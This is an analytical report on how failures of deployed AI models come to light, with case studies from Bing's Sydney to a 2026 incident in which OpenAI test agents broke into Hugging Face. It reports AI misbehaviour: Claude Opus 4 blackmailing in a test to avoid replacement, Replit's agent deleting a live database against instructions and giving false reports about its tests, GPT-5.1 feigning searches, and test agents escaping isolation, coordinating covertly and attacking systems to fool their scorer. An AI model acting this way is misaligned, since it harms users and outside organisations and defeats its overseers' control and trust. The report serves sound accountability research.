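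To avoid counting an event twice, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and action within 60 days if their texts were similar enough. They checked 14 viral stories by hand. The method can still count one event twice, or count two events as one if two users lost files to the same agent in the same month.

Anyone can edit a screenshot, or crop out the prompt that told the model to misbehave. A link to a shared chat is much harder to fake, but many agents don't produce one. The researchers instructed Claude to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and ordinary errors. On 52 posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts couldn't verify most screenshots either, so this agreement doesn't show that the screenshots were authentic.

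A test on 52 posts is also too small to measure rare mistakes. If Claude wrongly passed one in 400 of the screened posts, about 460 of the 895 would be false positives. Even a genuine transcript may show a misunderstanding rather than scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that limited ability may better explain the more serious harms they found, such as deleted databases.

### Incident databases

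The AI Incident Database depends mainly on published reports, especially news stories. People submit links, and editors reduce duplication by grouping reports of the same event under one numbered incident. The editors also record who developed the system, who deployed it and who suffered harm. Entries use words such as "reportedly" for claims that the editors haven't verified.

The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page includes a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian ministry. Academics found that the report cited works that don't exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte admitted to limited use of AI and refunded part of the fee. The database groups five press reports into one incident and lists Deloitte as the deployer, but it lists the developer only as "large language model developers", so readers can't tell which model to avoid.

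News coverage favours deaths, large sums and unusual stories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their 698 incidents in the database. Automated collections can also confuse the count. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which draws on news articles, created an entry for coverage of the scheming study itself, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Anyone who added up entries from both sources would count a summary of nearly 700 incidents as one more incident.

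METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection with stricter criteria. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rates how far each agent exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal this. It found elements of both in 25 cases. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, though such a case would also be the hardest to document.

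### What the developer cannot see

Even a developer with good tools has only some of the relevant conversations. The usage patterns in the *Clio* paper come from the consumer versions of Claude and exclude business customers. Anthropic's safety investigations also covered some traffic from its own API, but none from trusted organisations whose data it had agreed not to retain. Conversations on Amazon Bedrock generally stay with AWS, and users of open-weight models may send the developer nothing.

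The missing conversations differ from the rest, so a developer can't assume its results apply to them. If Claude rarely invented laboratory values on Claude.ai, for example, that would be only weak evidence that it rarely does so at a hospital whose software cuts off long notes.

Users may also believe they have reported a problem to the developer when they have not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a case in which, for months, xAI's chatbot Grok invented ticket numbers, review queues and contacts with human staff for a user who was submitting corrections to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia.

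Other harms happen after the conversation ends. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. After six weeks on medication he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The developer might have had a record of those conversations, but the clinic had the diagnosis and the response to treatment. In the Deloitte case, the false references caused harm in a finished document, where readers found them.

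*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) attributes the lack of knowledge largely to deliberate secrecy by technology companies. Secrecy explains why OpenAI's failure rates remain unpublished, but not why medical outcomes are missing, since OpenAI would have to obtain those from patients or their doctors.

### Frequency, severity and cause

| Source | How often a failure occurs | How serious it is | What caused it |
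|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's usage records | A rate for failures its tools recognise, in the traffic it keeps | Only what the text reveals | Possible if it compares versions of a model on similar users |
| Patient records | A rate among patients, limited to what doctors record | Diagnosis and course of illness | Order of events, but rarely proof |
| Posted transcripts | No rate; trends are ambiguous | Individual cases, if somebody verifies them | Clues, especially if the whole conversation is available |
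| News-based databases | No rate | Strongest for severe public cases | Only what an investigation or court has established |
| Tests with invented users | A rate under test conditions | No real harm to measure | Good evidence on what changes the model's answers |

Bergson and colleagues recommend following patients over time and including their chat logs. Patients could provide the logs themselves, so researchers would not need a developer's permission. The logs might show whether a delusion appeared before or after the chatbot began to agree with it. Researchers would also need logs and health outcomes from people who never became patients to find out how often similar conversations end without harm. The developer has many of those conversations but not the health outcomes.

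## Failures of released models that users or deployers noticed first

Usage records and patient files can provide failure rates, but they seldom show who first noticed a particular failure or what the developer did next. Individual cases can show both if enough of the dates are public.

Each case in this section meets three conditions. People outside the developer were already using the model or product. Someone outside reported or measured the failure before the company responsible gave a full public account of it. At least one company in the supply chain has since commented, so readers can compare its account with what users and reporters said. As a check, the section also includes two cases in which a developer found the failure first.

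Publicised cases cannot show what share of faults users notice first. Suppose a developer and its users notice 100 faults in a year. The developer catches 90 and fixes them without an announcement. Users notice the other ten, and newspapers report four of those. Anyone who relies on the newspapers will count four faults, all noticed by users, although the developer caught 90% of the total. Neither the newspapers' count nor the total of 100 includes faults that nobody noticed.

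The cases can still be compared by their delays. These include the detection lag and the *notification lag*, which is the time between a developer noticing a harm and telling the people affected.

### Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. OpenAI had developed the underlying model, and Microsoft ran it and built the product. Within days, users were posting hostile and erratic answers from the chatbot. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him his marriage was unhappy.

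Users in India had complained months earlier. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude and then insulting. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the answers were authentic, but they resemble those that Roose and others received in February 2023.

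The complaint reached Microsoft but apparently not anyone who could interpret it. According to Semafor, a customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, later wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback like this, but then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

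Microsoft gave its first explanation in mid-February, about 12 weeks after Gupta's post. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke it into answering in the wrong tone. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such problems would be impossible to find in a laboratory. He may have been right that short, scripted tests would miss a fault that appears only in long conversations. But Microsoft had also tested the chatbot on the public, which led to at least one detailed complaint on a forum, and such complaints did not reliably reach the engineers.

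TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI advised Microsoft in early 2023 to slow down adding its technology to Bing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, based on the same article, adds that OpenAI was concerned about launching without further training. The developer therefore seems to have known of the risk and told its business partner, but Bing's users received no such warning.

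It is less certain who approved the tests in India. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that GPT-4 had gone through this review. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new Bing in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. He was partly repeating what others had told him.

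Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this in the same article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. But in April 2026, the Indian news site Madhyamam reported that Microsoft had confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, after an investigation by the New Yorker. According to the magazine, OpenAI had advised against the test, and OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting.

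Microsoft's later confirmation makes Kokotajlo's account more credible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 wrote the answers Gupta received. Microsoft had been testing chatbots based on earlier models in India since late 2020, and no published record shows which model answered Gupta.

### Whisper in hospitals, 2024

OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. In the accompanying model card, OpenAI warned that transcripts might include text nobody had spoken and cautioned against using Whisper in high-risk domains such as decision-making. Outsiders later found out how often this failure occurred and where people were using the model.

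Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured the failure in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In spring 2023 they used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and long pauses seemed to make the failure more likely. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark.

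A 1% risk per short recording can add up to a high risk over a whole appointment. If an appointment consisted of 100 such recordings, each with an independent 1% risk of an invention, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Real appointments differ from the recordings in the study, so this only illustrates how the risk accumulates.

It may also help explain why other figures were so much higher. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in an Associated Press investigation that one researcher had found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and that a software developer had found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. Both were informal counts of whole transcripts. Schellmann also co-authored Koenecke's study, so the investigation is not fully independent of it.

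The investigation found that the company Nabla had built its note-taking tool for doctors on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool. Nabla said it had fine-tuned the model on medical language, knew that Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem.

The integrator had therefore received OpenAI's warning but used the model in medicine anyway. The licence didn't prevent this, since it allows almost any use of Whisper, and OpenAI couldn't see who was running the downloaded weights. The investigation doesn't establish what each clinic or doctor knew about the risk. A doctor who had read the model card would have learned that Whisper can invent text, but not how often it does so or that pauses make it more likely.

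Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes a week later had no recording to check it against. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also means that an invented sentence may never be detected.

The error rates are now out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test in December 2023, most of the invented text they had found that spring no longer appeared. OpenAI released newer transcription models in March 2025 and reported lower error rates for them. But anyone can still download the old versions of Whisper, and products that use them still have their faults. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool in 2026 would need to ask which transcription model it uses and whether the recordings are kept long enough for doctors to check them.

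### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly. One asked as a joke whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

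Flattery is hard to detect through ordinary monitoring because many users like it. A few days after releasing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained in more detail how the update had passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains such updates by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

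The company then tested the finished version in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none used for release decisions measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered harm by malicious users, so flattery was largely outside their scope |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
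| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

The trial could hardly have corrected the fault, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and the trial also partly measured approval. A version that had learned to flatter would do well at both stages. Only the hands-on testing gave a sign of a problem, but OpenAI released the update because the trial results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

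OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, give a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of these employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the update's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but in that case OpenAI's process failed to capture a fairly precise warning.

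OpenAI had other reasons to look for the problem. Under its published principles for model behaviour, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These users were not complaining, so a count of complaints would not have included them.

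The withdrawal also didn't fully remove the fault. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included the March version. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and programming. That version was the default again during the months when reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions multiplied.

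Users learned about the update mainly from using it. Altman had announced it on X as an improvement in intelligence and personality, but OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update proactively and included too little detail in its release notes. The company promised to list known limitations with future updates and to treat behavioural faults as a reason to stop a release.

### Claude's degraded answers, August to September 2025

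GPT-4o's flattery came from training, so every user received it. In August 2025, faults in the software around Anthropic's models made some answers worse, although the models' weights had not changed. Users began to complain early in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

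The investigation found three separate faults:

| Fault | Models affected | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers, from 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | At most 0.18% | Less than 0.0004% |
| Servers inserted unlikely text, from 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Share not published | Not affected | Not affected |
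| A compiler fault removed likely words, from late August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Share not published | Not affected | Not affected |

Anthropic had set up the wrong servers to handle very long inputs. On 29 August, a change in how it distributed traffic sent many more ordinary requests to them. The overall share of misrouted requests was small for most of the month, but the wrong servers handled at least one message from roughly three in ten users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in those weeks. Claude Code users send many requests, and even if only 0.8% are misrouted, a programmer who sends 50 independent requests has a one in three chance of encountering the fault.

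Once a server had answered a user, that user's next messages were likely to go to the same server. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another.

The second fault was easier to recognise because it could put Thai characters in the middle of an answer to an English prompt, or obvious errors in a program. Anthropic removed the cause on 2 September.

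#### The compute supplier's software

The third fault involved software from a compute supplier. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's TPU chips, and a compiler called XLA translates Anthropic's programs into instructions for those chips. To choose the next word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, and software then picks at random among the most likely ones. Finding the most likely candidates takes time because the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method.

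The fault emerged in stages:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most likely word. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which word was most likely. Anthropic added a workaround.
2. In late August 2025, it rewrote this part of the software to remove the disagreement, and deleted the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
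3. The workaround had also been hiding a defect in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A software fault could have serious consequences even when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Suppose Claude is copying a potassium level of 4.1 and assigns 98% probability to the final digit 1. If the software drops that candidate, Claude has to write a different digit, and the laboratory value will be wrong. Anthropic doesn't report an error of this kind.

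The defect came and went depending on unrelated operations, including whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic sent Google's compiler engineers a short program that reproduced it, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Google had the expertise to repair the compiler but would not have seen Claude's bad answers on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic, which had the answers and the complaints, had to trace them to Google's software.

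#### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests and tries the change on a small group. These checks didn't pick up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming agent that writes a faulty line may notice and correct it, so it still passes the test, but its user has waited longer and seen the mistake.

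Anthropic's limits on staff access to conversations slowed the diagnosis further. Engineers often could not examine a bad answer to reproduce the fault unless a user had submitted it as feedback. Relaxing the limits for all users would expose many private conversations to find a few faulty ones. Anthropic instead asked users to submit examples and promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also said it would test its live systems continuously.

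Customers first received only short notices. Anthropic said on 12 September, in a public status page entry titled *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and acted against each. It published the full explanation on 17 September. Neither page mentions messages to individual customers whose requests had gone wrong. A company that used Claude to summarise contracts in August would have had to work out for itself which summaries to check.

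The repair also reached Bedrock customers later. Anthropic began to correct the routing on 4 September and finished on its own service and Google's by 16 September. The correction reached all of Bedrock by 18 September. Far fewer requests were affected there, so the delay probably did less damage than one might expect from the dates.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem half a year later, this time with faults in its products. Users reported from early March 2026 that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, attributes the complaints to three changes. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents. Customers who called the models directly through the API were not affected.

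On 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to have frozen. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results with less reasoning. Anthropic told users about this within the program, and most kept the new default, but many said the answers had become worse. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

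Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which includes why it edited a file or ran a command. On 26 March, Anthropic made another change, which was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again at every later step of the session. Claude carried on working without its earlier reasoning, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

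The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One experiment, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

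The last change, made on 16 April, was an instruction for the model to keep its text short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic was both developer and integrator here, but it still learned of the problems from its users. Its access to the weights and training data helped little, because the model hadn't changed. Many employees were using a different version of the program from the one customers had. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to introduce risky changes gradually.

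The improvements it had promised in September 2025 did not prevent this, but they were mainly designed to find faults in how servers run a model. Wherever the fault lay, companies that had built products on the Agent SDK could find that their agents got worse even though they had changed nothing and the model's name was the same.

### Replit's deleted database, July 2025

When the integrator and the developer are different companies, it is harder to tell whose failure a user has found. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, the agent relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models. That month, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an application and describing his progress on X.

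According to Lemkin's posts, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent had also filled the application with invented people and given him false reports about its tests. After the deletion, it told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

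Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because he was working with the agent and questioned it about the missing data. Its reply that it had "panicked" drew a lot of attention, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Users who believed its claim that the data couldn't be restored might have lost their records permanently.

This failure had two necessary causes. The model issued a destructive command despite an instruction not to change anything, which is a behavioural hazard. Replit had also given the agent access to the live database and relied on a written instruction to prevent changes. A software restriction could have blocked the command regardless of how the model behaved.

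Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility within days. He wrote that such a deletion should never be possible and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The company also worked on making recovery easier and on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures protect Replit's customers from similar mistakes by any model.

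They do little for customers of other integrators, who may give the same model similar access. Anthropic was better placed to examine whether its models tend to ignore such instructions, but Lemkin and Replit discussed the case as a fault in Replit's product. Neither said publicly which model issued the command or whether Replit reported the behaviour to the model's developer.

### What determined the delays

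The table compares the cases that have a reasonably clear starting date. Whisper isn't included because OpenAI's general warning came before the complaints.

| Case | First known outside report | First full or partial public explanation | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 23 November 2022 | Mid-February 2023 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 days |
| Replit | 18 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 2 days |
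| Claude's serving faults | Early August 2025 | By 12 September 2025 | 5 weeks |
| Claude Code | Early March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious in a single answer, and millions of people received the new version at the same time. A deleted database is just as easy to notice. The Claude faults affected different users at different times, and any one poor answer could have occurred by chance. To identify these faults, the developer needed to see a pattern across conversations. It had an advantage because it could pool them, but weak tests and restricted access to the conversations limited that advantage.

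This explanation doesn't fit Bing, because the fault Gupta described was conspicuous. But the complaint came from a small test market and was posted on a general support forum. The February users had far more influence because their conversations appeared on the front page of the New York Times.

These delays are probably shorter than usual, because all five faults annoyed or alarmed people who could post about them in public. A plausible laboratory value that a model had invented would not cause that reaction.

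### Failures that a developer found first

Developers sometimes find and publish failures that users have not reported. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In 84% of the trials in which the new model shared its values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer.

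Anthropic published this result on the day it released the model. It then ran similar tests on 16 models, including some that OpenAI, Google and other companies had already released, and many of them also resorted to blackmail (*Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. Users would have struggled to discover this tendency, because few of them threaten a model's existence and also give it the means to protect itself.

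The scenario was deliberately extreme and left the model few alternatives, so the 84% blackmail rate doesn't predict how often Claude would blackmail anyone at an ordinary company. Customers learned from the test about a possible hazard before harm occurred, but not how likely that harm was in their own use.

OpenAI found a more ordinary failure by having a new model write fresh answers to users' earlier ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and using another model to check the answers for deception. In a December 2025 report on these *production evaluations*, it said that GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser only to do a calculation, while acting as if it had searched for information. A fault in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser.

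A user who received the right result would have had little reason to suspect deception. OpenAI could recognise the deception because it had a record of what the model did with the browser as well as the answer. This method would be less useful for Whisper's invented sentences, which a developer can identify only if it also has the recording.

Some faults that developers find remain private for a long time. In December 2024, Anthropic found and corrected a fault that made its software drop the most likely word. It described this in a postmortem nine months later, and only because the correction had been hiding another fault.

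## Outside organisations affected by models under test in 2026

In 2026, several models under test reached the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in an earlier Anthropic test, but the engineer it targeted and his employer were fictional.

Most of these models were unreleased, and the released ones ran without their usual safeguards, so the cases are poor evidence of how often products fail. They do show how a developer's warning reaches people who never chose to use its model.

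A model under test has no customers, so only the developer and the organisations the model reaches can notice that something has gone wrong. Those organisations usually don't know that a test is taking place.

### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that people share. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. The table shows what each company knew and when.

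| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the run need not stop. | The break-in has not begun. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a program inside OpenAI's research environment. They take the program offline, and the tests resume two days later. | The break-in has not begun. |
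| 11–13 July | OpenAI doesn't notice that its agents are attacking Hugging Face. | Agents break into its production systems. It detects them within days. |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not connected its tests with the attack. | It publishes a disclosure. It knows that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model or who ran it. |
| 17 July | Having learned of the incident, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. | It receives the enquiry. |
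| 19 July | A new alert points to odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff see no link to Hugging Face. | It still doesn't know the source. |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and contact Hugging Face. | It replies that it has already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. |

The alert of 27 June was hard to interpret because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. But OpenAI had other evidence. By late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know in early July that these messages were significant.

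OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible came from runs launched on or after 7 July. OpenAI would have had to suspend this kind of test until it understood what the earlier agents had been doing.

The two companies could have connected their investigations sooner. Hugging Face had found the network name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents used for storage, and OpenAI had the agents' own records. But when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked only whether its data was safe. The shared credentials showed three days later that both companies might be investigating the same incident.

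#### An investigation without the leading models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to investigate the attack. Staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The company used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, and says this would usually take days.

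OpenAI's agents had been running without such filters, so in this case the filters slowed down only the victim. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, which also keeps stolen credentials from being sent outside the company. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

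Hugging Face considered two explanations for the attack, both wrong: somebody had got past the safeguards of a hosted model, or somebody was using an open-weight model without restrictions. A company that doesn't know about a developer's internal test has little reason to suspect one. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who the attacker was. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A wrong guess about the source could have had serious consequences while the attacker was unknown.

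On 16 July, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which they could do immediately, while it was still assessing whether the attack had affected any customer's data. The only customer content that the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected several details, including the length of the attack.

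### What METR could confirm

OpenAI's own account is the main source for what the company knew and when. OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked in its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

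METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI both date the start of the attack to 11 July.

OpenAI's first explanation, in its statement of 21 July, was that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might conclude that it only needed to keep answers away from its agents. If METR is right, the hazard is broader, because the agents were trying to deceive the system that judged them.

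METR's investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover who at OpenAI knew what, OpenAI's own investigation, or the incidents during training. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so the account of the 27 June decision relies on OpenAI's own statements. Hugging Face's disclosure independently supports one important point, because the company published it on 16 July, before anyone had told it where the agents came from.

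*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. It gives the same account of how the match came about, but places OpenAI's first enquiry on 16 July instead of 17 July. Both versions come from OpenAI, so the talk doesn't independently confirm the company's report.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR says these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

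The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for setting the terms of the investigation and limiting it to a single week of a two-month episode. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's technical report omits the instructions its staff gave the agents, so readers can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to go so far.

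### Modal and JFrog

Two companies that supply computing and software were also involved. Neither was the agents' main target, and the companies seem to have received different kinds of information.

#### Modal

Modal Labs is a compute supplier in New York. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents broke into an application that one of Modal's customers had put online, and they later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, as saying that the agents exploited the customer's vulnerable code and that Modal's platform was not compromised. OpenAI's report gives the same account.

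It is unclear when Modal learned of this. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners, but gave no names or dates. Bubna's comments appeared the next day, so Modal knew within 20 days of the break-in. Modal may have had little chance of noticing earlier by itself, because compute suppliers normally can't see what their customers' programs are doing.

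The customer is even harder to trace. Dubach reports that Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July, saying that the application resembled CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, but had been set up by an unknown third party. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, were not involved. OpenAI's promise covered the owners of services, so the person whose account or application the agents had used would be warned only if the service passed the warning on.

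#### JFrog

JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI ran a copy on its own servers so that agents under test could install packages without direct access to the internet. On 26 June, agents took control of that copy. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws "responsibly and immediately". JFrog knew by then that OpenAI's models had found and used the flaws, but OpenAI had made this public on 21 July, and JFrog doesn't say whether the first report mentioned it. OpenAI's account of 6 July refers only to the vulnerability. JFrog may therefore have learned of the model's behaviour up to two weeks after it learned of the vulnerability, but the two accounts don't settle this.

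A report of the flaw was enough for JFrog to repair Artifactory, but it would not have adequately warned other companies that run agents on it. Many of the messages between OpenAI's agents required no flaw, so a patch can't prevent messages of that kind. The agents used permissions that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and as METR understands it, Artifactory isn't designed to stop users from communicating in this way.

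JFrog published a warning of this kind on 5 August, after OpenAI's talk at Black Hat. It said that agents can turn even a leftover upload credential into a shared memory, and told customers to assume that agents will find and use anything they can access. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the messages about ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI has a policy for reporting flaws that it finds in other companies' software, including flaws it finds while using that software. A report under this policy gives the software maker something specific to fix. It is less clear who should receive a report about a model's behaviour, which might concern the software maker, all of its customers, or anyone who runs similar agents.

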